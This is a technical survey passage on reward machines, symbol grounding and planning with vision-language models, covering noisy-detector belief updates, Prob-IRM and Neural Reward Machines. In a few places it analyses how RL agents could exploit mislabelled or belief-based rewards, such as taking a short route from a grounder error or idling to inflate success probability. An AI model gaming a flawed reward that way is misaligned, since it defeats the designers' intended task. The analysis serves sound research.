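Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model (VLM) a PDDL file, a goal and a first-person camera view of a simulated home. The VLM chooses where to look and which containers to open, and proposes facts such as Inside(apple, fridge). A control program accepts an object's proposed location only if several viewpoints support it or the agent confirms it by interacting with the object, for instance by briefly picking it up. Once the agent has the facts the goal requires, it stops exploring and plans.

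A language model then writes the plan, but at each step it can only write an action whose preconditions hold. A tree search compares the possible continuations using standard planning heuristics. Every finished plan is therefore executable according to the PDDL file. It will also work in the home if the file is correct and the agent has identified the right objects.

The tests covered 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. With Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, the agent succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% to 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks. The largest of these models, choosing each action directly from the camera image, succeeded in 62.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 26.9% of ALFWorld tasks. Gemini-3-Flash, choosing actions the same way, succeeded in 91.0% and 50.8%.

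In ALFWorld, with the largest model, the success rate was 32.3% with the preconditions alone, 29.2% with the search alone, and 95.5% with both. The remaining failures came mainly from perception. About 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the initial state was wrong or incomplete, for example when the VLM missed a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had a usable state.

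### What a readable name guarantees

The search keeps predicates that help the planner, even if their names are misleading. In three sets of burger tasks, pix2pred needed to represent an empty hand and did so in three different ways: as empty_hands(robot), as a finger reading of at most 0.5, and as clear(robot). All three helped the planner, but a person could easily misread clear(robot), because the designers had also supplied a predicate called Clear, which means that nothing is on top of an object.

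In pix2pred's coffee task, JugFilled becomes false after the robot pours the first cup, yet the learned actions let the robot pour a second cup from the same jug. The planner can still plan with this predicate, but a designer who used it to check whether any coffee was left would get the wrong answer.

How much a predicate's name matters depends on the classifier. In pix2pred, the name is part of the question that the VLM answers, so the VLM's knowledge of doors and pickaxes makes it unlikely to swap the two. *TANDEM* (2026), a system that plans when a robot should hand control to a person, makes the question more precise by giving each predicate a written definition, which a VLM checks against the image. For example, IsOpen(x) is defined as "x is open".

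In UniPred, the classifier learns only from a predicate's pattern of effects and never receives its name. For HandEmpty, the opposite pattern, with +1 for picking up and −1 for putting down, would fit the demonstrations just as well. The classifier would then label a full hand as HandEmpty. This would not harm planning, because the search can also use the negation of any predicate.

Wang and colleagues tested how much meaningful names help UniPred by removing the names of skills and known predicates from the language model's prompt. The average success rate on three simulated tasks barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. This suggests that meaningful names speed up UniPred's search for useful predicates, and that good plans are not evidence that the names are correct.

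Only Wang and colleagues report accuracy for individual predicates. They tested classifiers for two predicates, InBox and HandEmpty, on 100 real images each, with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Each predicate was true in half of its images. After training on artificially varied copies of the demonstrations, the InBox classifier was right 97% of the time and the HandEmpty classifier 88%. Without the extra copies, the classifiers did poorly on the new scenes, especially the HandEmpty classifier.

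Athalye and colleagues instead examined failures by hand. They traced every failure on the real robot, and most of those in simulation, to the VLM mislabelling a predicate at test time. The VLM could not reliably tell whether a cup was under a particular valve of the juicer, regardless of whether the predicate was called UnderWasteValve, ReadyToReceiveWaste or WithinWasteRegion. They solved this by marking and labelling the two regions on the table. Inspecting failures finds the labelling errors that break plans, but misses errors in predicates that a successful plan didn't depend on.

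Even a fairly accurate classifier can often give a planner the wrong state when a plan depends on many facts. If ten labels must all be right and errors are independent, an accuracy of 97% per label gives a 74% chance of a correct state, and 88% gives only 28%. A planner can limit the effect of errors by taking a new image and replanning after each skill. A reward machine updates its state from the labels after every move, so the effect of an error can persist. On the six-move walk, with five propositions to label in each new image, a 97% accurate classifier would get all 30 labels right only 40% of the time.

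## Running a reward machine on detectors that make mistakes

A grounder is often a classifier trained on images labelled by people or a simulator, and it will be wrong about some new images. Suppose it mistakes the lava for an empty cell. On the six-move walk (gem, lava, door, lava, empty, pickaxe), the machine goes from { } to {door} to {door, pickaxe} and never gives the reward, although the agent has visited all three items. The second visit to the lava doesn't help, because the network receives the same image and so gives the same output. If errors were independent, a grounder that missed the lava 10% of the time would miss it on both visits only 1% of the time.

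If the grounder instead mistakes the gem for the pickaxe, the machine reaches the full set on move 3, when the agent steps onto the door. The machine never removes items from the set, so later labels can't correct the error. If the same grounder supplies the training rewards, the agent has an incentive to exploit the mistake. With γ = 0.9, the three-move route has a return of 0.81, while the real task takes at least six moves and has a return of 0.59 with correct labels.

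Repeated errors like these also occur outside grids. Li and colleagues (2022) mention a self-driving car that must detect red lights through a camera lens covered in slush. The slush is in every frame, so the frames aren't independent checks of whether the light is red.

### A hidden machine state

An agent with a fallible grounder has to estimate the machine state u. Li and colleagues (2024) describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent's observations may leave out part of the state. The full state is still the pair ⟨s, u⟩, and it changes as in the product MDP described earlier. The agent's observations depend only on s, so it never sees u directly.

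The grounder isn't part of this POMDP. Its outputs are a function of the agent's history hₜ (all observations and actions so far), so they contain no information that the agent lacks. A good grounder makes the best achievable behaviour easier to learn, but Li and colleagues prove that replacing one grounder with another doesn't change what that behaviour is.

Even correct labels add no information in principle if the observations show the whole environment state. In the grid, an agent with enough memory and training could work out from the images which items it has visited. Labels can add information when part of the environment is hidden. Li and colleagues give the example of an environment that is permanently in one of two states, where every observation looks the same and the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the state. The agent can only guess the state unless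 it is told whether a proposition that holds in just one of them is true.

Their agents receive the true rewards during training, so someone has to supply them using the correct labelling function. After training, the agents act without that function.

### Three ways to estimate the machine state

The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, trusts every label. The grounder M returns one set of propositions at each step, and the machine moves accordingly:

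ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

If the grounder produces probabilities, Naive treats a proposition as true when its probability is at least 0.5. The estimate û is a single machine state, so it cannot represent uncertainty, and one error affects every later estimate.

Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a belief over machine states, a probability ũ(u) for each state u. The grounder returns a probability M(hₜ)[σ] for every possible set of propositions σ, and the method adds up all the ways of arriving in u:

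ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)[σ], summed over all u′ and σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

This treats each label as fresh evidence. (A refinement by Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, also takes account of the detector's measured error rates.)

Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) skips the update rule. Its model takes the whole history and directly predicts a distribution over machine states:

ũₜ = M(hₜ).

One way to build such a model is to train a recurrent network on histories labelled with the true machine state. The network can then learn to count two looks at the same cell as one piece of evidence.

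Suppose a mining robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral. Its detector gives each cell a fixed probability of containing gold. If the robot keeps digging at a cell rated 0.3, each dig moves 30% of the remaining "no gold yet" probability to "has gold", so after k digs IBU's belief that the robot has gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Digs at the same cell | Naive | IBU | Correct probability |
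|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.657 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.972 | 0.3 |

The correct probability stays at 0.3 because either every dig at this cell yields gold or none does. IBU's arithmetic would be right for digs at different cells if the detector's errors at those cells were independent. Digging at two cells rated 0.3 would then give a 51% chance of finding gold in at least one.

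An easy fix for this small grid is to update the belief only on the first dig at each cell. Li and colleagues used this rule as their version of TDM in the mining task. The rule doesn't carry over to camera images, where the robot may never see exactly the same image twice but similar images still tend to produce similar errors.

### Which methods can be correct

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if there is an ideal model M with which it always produces the correct probabilities, Pr(uₜ | hₜ). All three methods are consistent when the observations show the whole environment state, because a perfect grounder then exists and each method can use it to track the machine exactly. The mining robot's problem comes from its imperfect grounder.

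When part of the environment is hidden, only TDM is consistent. In the earlier environment with two permanent, equally likely states, suppose proposition A holds in only one of them, and the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ once A holds and then stays there. If the observations give no information about which state the environment is in, the correct belief is 50% for each machine state, which Naive can't represent.

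IBU can represent uncertainty about the machine's state, but it can't always correct its belief when later observations reveal more about the past. Suppose the first observation reveals nothing and the second shows that the environment has been in the other state all along. A has therefore never held, and the correct probability of u₁ drops from 0.5 to 0. IBU only moves probability along the machine's transitions, and no transition leads out of u₁, so its belief in u₁ stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the grounder returns. TDM avoids this problem because its model can output any distribution for any history.

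Consistency guarantees only that a suitable model exists. A network trained on too few examples can still give wrong answers, and some machine transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn. TDM also needs a new model for every reward machine. If the designer changed the grid task to require the pickaxe, lava and door in that order, a classifier for the five propositions would still work, but a TDM network would need retraining.

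### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mining grid and three harder environments.

- In Traffic Light, a car drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. Running a red light leads to a penalty, but only once the car gets home.
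- In Kitchen, a robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't find out without entering the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. The colours come from a set of 18 and change every episode.

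For each of these three environments, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, along with the correct propositions and machine states. This came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. All three methods trained their models on the same episodes. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models also kept training on data from the agent during RL, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures there.

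The table shows typical behaviour after training.

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs at a pyrite cell rated 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
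| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

In Traffic Light, the chance that the light is red is usually below 50%, so Naive records no violation after a blind crossing. The agent still receives the true penalty at the end of the trip, but by then the estimated machine state is the same as after a legal crossing, so the agent probably has trouble connecting the penalty with what it did at the intersection. IBU and TDM record a chance that the light was red, and their agents learn to face the light and wait.

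In Kitchen, IBU treats every step in the foyer as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done, so after t steps its belief is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ for each chore. After ten steps, this is 98% for each chore and 95% for all three together, although the correct probability for all three is 4%. The agent therefore has little incentive to enter the kitchen. Naive works here only because one in three is less than half, so it treats every chore as not done and the robot goes into the kitchen, where it can look. If most chores were usually done in advance, Naive would treat them all as done and leave the robot with nothing to do.

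TDM learned about as quickly as an agent with oracle labels and ended with similar returns in every environment. A recurrent agent without the reward machine made little progress in any of them. In tests on 100 recorded episodes of random behaviour, TDM also gave the most accurate machine-state estimates in all four environments.

In Colour Matching, the agents using Naive and IBU solved the task even though both methods estimated the machine state poorly on the recorded episodes. Most of the uncertainty arises when the car is near the distance at which it starts to count as touching a pillar, and an agent can avoid this by driving closer. An agent can therefore learn to stay out of situations where its detector is unreliable, as long as the training rewards are correct.

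Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, as a detector in Traffic Light, without training it for the task. They gave it a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the red triangle, which marks the agent. With these answers, Naive and IBU estimated the machine state almost as accurately as they did with the specially trained classifier. The test used recorded episodes and didn't train an agent. The picture was easy to read, and newer models would probably do at least as well. But a better model wouldn't remove the main difficulty in this environment, because the camera doesn't show the light when the car reverses.

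### Learning the machine from noisy labels

So far we have assumed that the reward machine is correct and only the labels are unreliable. If the agent has to learn the machine too, a single false label can make a correct machine look wrong. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which handles this by letting the learner ignore some of its data in exchange for a penalty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended Prob-IRM to neural policies and continuous environments.

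The method starts by working out how far to trust each detection. Take the office grid, which has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines, and suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time both at a coffee machine and elsewhere. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent really is at a coffee machine:

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

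This probability, called the posterior, is much lower than 99% because the agent is rarely at a coffee machine, so false alarms make up a large share of all detections. By the same calculation, a sensor that is right 97% of the time gives a posterior of only 0.38.

Learning then proceeds as follows.

1. The agent records the probability of every proposition at every step, and whether the episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. The method assumes that this outcome is known for certain.
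2. The method draws ten definite versions of each record by tossing a weighted coin for every proposition. It then removes empty labels and immediate repetitions, so most versions of a successful coffee delivery become "coffee, office".
3. Each distinct version becomes a training example with a penalty, which is higher if the version came up more often. Rare versions are more likely to contain sensor errors and cost less to ignore.
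4. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, searches for logical rules that describe the machine. It minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of all examples that the machine gets wrong.
5. The agent trains with this machine, using the same belief update as IBU. If the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the known outcomes, the method learns a new machine and the policy starts again from scratch.

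The penalties in step 4 could also make the learner discard something real. Parac and colleagues describe a task that the agent can complete by visiting either A or B. Adding a transition to the machine carries a penalty of 6, while ignoring either of the two successful examples carries a penalty of 5. The learner therefore ignores B and learns a machine that accepts only A. As more visits to B come in, the penalty for ignoring B rises to 7, and the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B. In theory this switching can go on forever, but each switch needs more data than the last, and reaching the hundredth would take over two billion episodes.

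*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) converts uncertain labels into definite ones and improves its estimate of the labelling function as the agent explores. When the estimate changes significantly, the method discards its examples and relearns the reward machine. Because the estimate improves through repeated visits to the same states, the method is hard to use in continuous environments.

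### How much noise Prob-IRM can handle

The 2024 experiments used three tasks in the office grid: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four locations in order. The researchers adjusted the sensors to give posteriors of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Because only two of the 108 cells contain coffee machines, a posterior of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time.

Prob-IRM often did as well as agents with a handwritten machine, and in a comparable number of episodes, when only the sensors for the first step of a task were noisy. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the four-location task. Parać and colleagues found that when all three relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably down to a posterior of about 0.75, but didn't finish within 24 hours at 0.5.

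The 2026 version used posteriors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and added three tasks in a continuous world where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. With noise only in the first step, Prob-IRM solved all six tasks, with returns close to those with a handwritten machine. Returns dropped clearly only in the four-location task at 0.8, because of a single difficult set of maps. An earlier method, ISA, which learns machines in a similar way but treats every label as correct, did well in the office grid without noise and much worse with it. A recurrent agent without a machine failed all three office tasks even with perfect sensors.

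At a posterior of 0.8, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. A sampled version of a successful episode is only useful if it keeps every required event. If each event survives with probability 0.8, this happens 51% of the time with three events and 33% with five. Noise also slows down the search for a reward machine. In the four-location task, ILASP took an average of 27% of the running time at a posterior of 0.8, compared with 0.2% at 1.0.

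These tests used artificial sensors with known error rates. Parac and colleagues also ran a test that replaced the sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the proposition. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but both ended below the best possible return, so the detectors limited the result here more than the learned machine did.

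### When the reward also depends on the detector

Li and colleagues' agents trained on true rewards, so a bad estimate of the machine state could confuse them but couldn't pay them. Prob-IRM instead calculates the reward from the belief. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the reward for a step is the rise in the probability of the success state minus the rise in the probability of the failure state. Any error that increases the belief in success is therefore a source of reward. (The same risk arises for grounders that learn without labels.)

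Because Prob-IRM uses IBU's update, its belief can grow while nothing happens. An agent that stays at the coffee machine by walking into a wall gets the same detection at every step, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. The higher belief alone earns no reward, since the agent still has to reach the office.

In the grid, however, an agent could earn reward by waiting. Suppose the grounder, when shown a certain empty cell, gives a probability of 0.02 each to the pickaxe, the lava and the door. An agent that stays on this cell for 79 moves raises the belief that it has visited all three above 0.5, the threshold at which Prob-IRM ends the episode. By then it has collected a total reward of about 0.5 without visiting any of them. The real route earns more reward and takes only six moves, but an agent that hasn't found it yet could settle for waiting.

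Parac and colleagues report that repeated labels had little practical effect in their experiments, although false success did build up in the coffee task when all three sensors were noisy. The handwritten machine can go straight from its starting state to success if coffee and office appear in the same label, so a little probability moved into the success state at every step, and some episodes could end too early. This probability built up more slowly in the machine that Prob-IRM learned, and agents using that machine outperformed those using the handwritten one.

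## Learning to recognise a task's propositions from reward

Most of the detectors described so far learned from images labelled by a person or a simulator. In Umili and colleagues' version of the grid, the images have no labels. The agent has the eight-state machine for its task, and at every step the environment gives it a reward that depends on how many of the three items it has visited. If the reward rises when the agent steps onto a cell, that cell must contain an item the agent had not yet visited, although the agent can't tell from the reward which one. The agent uses many such clues to train a grounder.

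Researchers call this semi-supervised symbol grounding. The learner is given the rules that connect the symbols to an outcome, and it observes the outcome but never the symbols. A popular benchmark outside RL provides images of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. A system that is programmed to add has to learn what each digit looks like. In the grid, the reward machine takes the place of addition.

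### Turning the machine into matrices

A reward machine's transitions between states are discrete, so, as with Latplan's bits, a wrong prediction doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Umili and colleagues' Neural Reward Machine replaces these transitions with probabilistic ones. At each time t, the grounder outputs p(t), a probability for each of the five symbols, and the system keeps a belief q(t), a probability for each of the eight machine states.

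Each symbol i has an 8 by 8 matrix M[i]. The entry in row u and column u′ is 1 if symbol i takes the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the previous belief by M[i] gives the belief that would follow if symbol i were certain. The new belief is an average of these results, weighted by the probabilities of the symbols:

q(t) = Σᵢ p(t)[i] · q(t−1)M[i].

Another matrix, Mᵣ, lists the reward for each machine state, so q(t)Mᵣ gives a probability for each possible reward. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single step is −log of the probability the system assigned to the reward the agent received.

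Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, describe the same design as a general-purpose network layer. To load a known task, they write its transitions into the matrices as ones and zeros and freeze them, which leaves only the grounder to train. (Training can also adjust the matrices, as in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), which learns the machine too.)

The formula for q(t) is the same as in Independent Belief Updating, so it also treats repeated looks at one cell as independent evidence. Here, however, training counteracts the resulting error. If the agent waits on an empty cell and its belief that it has visited the items keeps growing, the predicted reward diverges from the actual reward. The loss then rises, and training lowers the probabilities that caused the divergence.

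### One update by hand

On the third move of the six-move walk, the agent steps from the lava to the door. Suppose the grounder already recognises the lava, so all the belief is on {lava}, but its classification of the door image is uncertain. Let R₁ be the reward for having visited one item and R₂ the reward for two. The table shows the update and one training step.

| Symbol | Probability before | Next machine state | Reward there | Change in score | Probability after |
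|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe | 0.30 | {lava, pickaxe} | R₂ | +0.3 | 0.38 |
| door | 0.20 | {lava, door} | R₂ | +0.2 | 0.23 |
| lava | 0.10 | {lava} | R₁ | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| gem | 0.10 | {lava} | R₁ | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| empty | 0.30 | {lava} | R₁ | −0.3 | 0.21 |

The new belief is 0.3 on {lava, pickaxe}, 0.2 on {lava, door} and 0.5 on {lava}. The system therefore predicts R₂ with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The agent receives R₂, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

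The grounder gives each symbol a score, and the softmax function turns the five scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The slope of this loss with respect to a symbol's score is pᵢ − pᵢ/0.5 for the pickaxe and the door, and pᵢ for the other three. Moving each score in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step of size 1, gives the changes in the table. In practice, training can only change the scores through the network's weights, so the calculation continues back through the layers to those weights.

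After this step the grounder assigns a higher probability to the image showing an unvisited item, but it still rates "pickaxe" as more likely than "door". Three moves later, the agent reaches the real pickaxe and the reward rises again. If both images meant "pickaxe", the machine would not have advanced the second time, so the grounder learns to give them different labels. It may still swap the two, because the items are interchangeable in this task. If the task required the pickaxe, the lava and the door in that order, only one symbol would advance the machine at each stage, so every rise in reward would identify a symbol.

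The belief before the move depends on earlier images. If the grounder's label for the lava had been uncertain, the same reward would also have changed how it labels the lava.

### Learning the policy and the labels together

The agent learns to act while the grounder is still learning to label.

1. The agent chooses its moves using features of the current image and the belief q(t). An RL algorithm called A2C updates the policy every five steps.
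2. The system records the images and rewards of each episode.
3. After every 120 episodes, the grounder trains on the recordings, going through them up to 100 times.

A full run takes 10,000 episodes. The labels are random at first, so the belief is useless to the policy until the grounder improves, which requires the agent to reach the items. *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method on a task in which the agent had to collect the pickaxe and the gem, then go to the door, avoiding the lava throughout. The grounder could learn to recognise the door only from episodes in which the agent completed the task. It predicted rewards fairly accurately from early on, but its accuracy on single images peaked only after about 800 of the 1,000 episodes.

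This scheme suits RL algorithms that use new experience immediately and then discard it, as A2C does. Many others store experience and reuse it later, and *DeepDFA* points out that a stored belief comes from an older grounder and may not match the current grounder's belief. Counterfactual experiences, which helped greatly when the labels came from an oracle, carry a similar risk, because one wrong label can put a wrong reward and a wrong machine state into all of them.

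### Why a reward at the end teaches little

Suppose the environment gave a reward only for completing the task. In the six-move walk, the agent sees five different images after its moves, since it visits the lava twice. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to label these images. The table shows how many of these labellings fit the rewards, for the full walk and for one that stops a move early.

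| Walk | Possible labellings | Fit a final reward only | Fit the graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six moves | 3,125 | 330 | 48 |
| First five moves | 625 | 541 | 48 |

Early in training, far more walks are unfinished than completed. If the only reward comes at the end, a grounder that labels every image "empty" fits all the unfinished walks perfectly. A completed walk shows that the last image must be one of the three items, but it reveals little about the earlier images.

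This is why Umili and colleagues use the graded reward. The eight states of this machine share four reward values, because all states with the same number of visited items are equally far from the end. They call this reward potential-based shaping, but they formally define it to depend only on the current machine state, not on the difference between two potentials. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't automatically apply.

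The graded reward also takes more work to provide. In the experiments, the simulator could calculate it because it had the correct labelling function, which is what the agent was trying to learn. Outside a simulator, a person or a sensor would have to report after every move how far the agent had got. These reports wouldn't have to name the items, but producing them could take as much work as labelling the images.

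A single label at the end of each sequence can be enough to learn the symbols if the data are varied. In *DeepDFA*, a grounder learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using only a label for whether the whole sequence satisfied a given formula. The training data contained every possible sequence of up to five symbols, including sequences of a single image. Averaged over 20 formulas, the method was more accurate than standard sequence networks on sequences two and three times longer than those in training. An agent exploring a grid gets much less varied data, because it sees mostly empty cells and rarely completes the task by chance.

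### Results with coordinates and images

Umili and colleagues tested the method in two versions of the grid. The agent receives its two coordinates in the map version and the 64 by 64 picture in the image version. Four of the eight tasks involved visiting items, and the other four also forbade one or two items. They compared the method with a recurrent network without a reward machine, and with an ordinary reward machine that had oracle labels. All three used A2C.

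With the graded reward, the learned grounder led to almost the same returns as oracle labels, especially in the map version. The recurrent network did much worse and often converged early to a poor policy, particularly in tasks with forbidden items. The 2026 experiments repeated the comparison with ten runs per setting instead of five. The agent with oracle labels always reached the maximum return of 100, and the agent with the learned grounder came close.

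The 2026 experiments also used a reward that came only at the end, with a penalty when the agent stepped on a forbidden item. On the visiting tasks, the agent with oracle labels reached a return of only about 70 to 80 and then got worse. The agent with the learned grounder had a lower return, slightly above the recurrent network's. In the tasks with forbidden items, the agents with a reward machine settled at around 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. They had learned to avoid the forbidden items but not to complete the task. Even correct labels didn't solve the problem, so exploration is a large part of it.

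In the image version of these tasks, the learned grounder did better than oracle labels, which Umili and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that forbidden items are easier to recognise than the others because stepping on one leads to an immediate penalty.

An agent can earn high returns even if the grounder swaps labels, so Umili and colleagues measured the labels directly in 2023. They used recordings of 40 simulated episodes, half of them successful, each with 30 images and 30 rewards. They trained a grounder on four fifths of the episodes and tested it on the rest. The system could predict whole reward sequences with top accuracy even when it confused the gem with the pickaxe, which the agent could collect in either order. A network without the machine predicted only 40% of sequences correctly, because it almost never predicted the two rarest rewards.

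### Searching for the states that matter

In *Grounding Subgoals of Temporal Logic Tasks in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Fekri (2024) use only a success or failure label at the end of each episode, and compensate for this limited feedback with deliberate exploration. Their agent compares successful and failed episodes to find a state whose first visit makes success more likely, then returns to that state and searches for the next one. After finding all the sequences of states that complete the task, it solves an integer program (an optimisation problem over whole numbers) to assign symbols to the states so that every sequence takes the task's machine to its final state.

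In a letter grid, the AntZone environment and the game MiniHack, this method identified more symbols correctly than a network that learned through a fixed automaton from the same kind of final label. Xu and Fekri attribute part of the difference to symbols that the agent rarely or never visits early in training, which such a network can't learn. Their method assumes a controller that can take the agent to any state it has discovered, and its integer program ties each symbol to exactly one of those states. The method also excludes machines with loops and formulas with "always", so a designer could not use it for G ¬gem.

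### One grounder for 10,000 tasks

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti et al., 2026) keeps the uninformative reward but changes the task from episode to episode. The reward is 1 when the agent satisfies the formula, −1 when it can no longer satisfy it, and 0 otherwise. Different tasks give different information about what an image shows. If the agent succeeds at F pickaxe ∧ F door, the last image could show either item. If it succeeds at F door, the last image must show a door, and a grounder that had swapped the two labels would predict the wrong reward. All tasks share one grounder, so what it learns from an easy task also helps with harder ones.

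When the agent acts, the grounder chooses the most likely symbol, and a program uses it to simplify the formula, as when F lava dropped out of the earlier example. A graph neural network, which processes data arranged as nodes and links, then encodes the remaining formula for the policy. The simplification can't handle probabilities, so the agent must use a single symbol at every step. If that symbol is wrong, the rest of the task can change, as it can with the Naive method.

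Pannacci and colleagues trained the grounder through a Neural Reward Machine for each episode's task. Translating formulas into machines takes too long during training, so they prepared the machines for 10,000 formulas in advance. They discarded most episodes that ended without a reward or penalty, keeping only those in which the grounder's labels implied that the agent had completed or failed the task, since at least one of those labels must be wrong. They also pretrained the formula encoder on a toy problem and froze it, which made learning more stable while the grounder was still unreliable.

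The main test environment is a 7 by 7 grid with two each of five items: pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg. Their positions change in every episode. FlatWorld, the other environment, is a continuous plane with coloured circles in random places. The comparison includes a 2020 method by Kuo and colleagues that builds a network structured like each formula and doesn't produce explicit labels. Pannacci and colleagues identify it as the only earlier multi-task method that doesn't need a known labelling function. The table gives average returns over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. Indented rows show harder formulas that the agents had not trained on.

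| Tasks | Learned grounder | 2020 method | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits in partial order | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| – sequences of 15 items | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| – 12 sequences at once | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, with a forbidden item | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| – sequences of 5 items | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| – 3 sequences at once | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
| FlatWorld, visits in order | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
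| – sequences of 4 zones | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| – 2 sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, with a forbidden zone | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

In the grid, learning the labels barely reduced returns compared with using oracle labels. The grounder converged within 1 million frames, or 5% of a training run, so the policy had accurate labels for most of its training. Returns dropped on some tasks, such as sequences of five items and a forbidden one, but they also dropped with oracle labels. The 2020 method did badly partly because these formulas are much longer than those in its original tests.

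The grounder learned faster and more reliably in the grid tasks with a forbidden item, because violations also provide evidence. Without a forbidden item, the agent gets a reward only when it completes the whole formula. This fits the 2026 single-task results, in which forbidden items also seemed easiest to learn.

FlatWorld separates the two learning problems more clearly. The grounder's accuracy passed 95% on both kinds of task, but every policy failed the tasks with a forbidden zone. Better labels would not have fixed this, since the policy with oracle labels failed too. The returns on these tasks were near 0, which means that the agents succeeded about as often as they broke the rule, and many episodes may have ended with neither. In the ordinary visiting tasks, the grounder never reached 100% because it is hard to tell from an image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a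 circle. These errors probably explain some of the gap between 0.930 and 0.983 when the agent had to follow two sequences at once.

### What the grounders had to recognise

The single-task experiments used a grid in which the items never move. Pannacci and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Neural Reward Machines*, note that a fixed layout reduces grounding to recognising one image per symbol. The grounder can learn to tell that the agent is at the door from the agent's position in the image, without learning what a door looks like. If the door moved, the grounder could keep reporting it in the old place. The image version of the experiment is therefore closer to the map version than it seems, since both can be solved by memorising positions.

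Random layouts rule out this strategy, so the multi-task results are better evidence that the grounder recognises the items themselves. The task is still easy for an image classifier, because Pannacci and colleagues shift each grid image so that the agent's cell is always in the centre, and every item of one kind has the same icon. They list noisy observations and symbols that refer to something other than the agent's location as future work. The method has not yet been tested on propositions such as "the agent has the key" or "the door is open", which are common in robot tasks.

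Neural Reward Machines also assume that exactly one symbol is true at a time, because softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the symbols. This is harmless in the grid, but a robot can be at the door, hold a key and see an open drawer at the same time. The standard workaround is to treat every combination of propositions as a separate symbol, so ten propositions require 1,024 symbols, each with its own matrix.

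Knowing which combinations are possible can make this manageable. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues used surveillance videos of two actors and nine propositions, such as whether a person is walking or running and whether the two are close together. Nine propositions have 512 combinations, but only 32 remained after excluding impossible ones, such as a person walking and running at the same time. The image network learned to recognise the activities from labels for longer events, such as "meeting", while a simple distance check determined whether the people were close.

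The system reached an F1 score of 0.85 on these events, compared with 0.78 for a Transformer and 0.56 for a recurrent network. The lead over the Transformer is uncertain because there were only three test videos, and each score is the best of three learning rates on those videos. Every training frame had an event label, which is far more supervision than a reward at the end of a task. The scores measure only the longer events, so they don't show how often the network was right about who was walking.

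## Learning the propositions and the reward machine together

The grounders in the previous section could learn from reward because the agent already had the reward machine for its task. An agent without one has to learn from the same data both which events matter and how they affect the reward.

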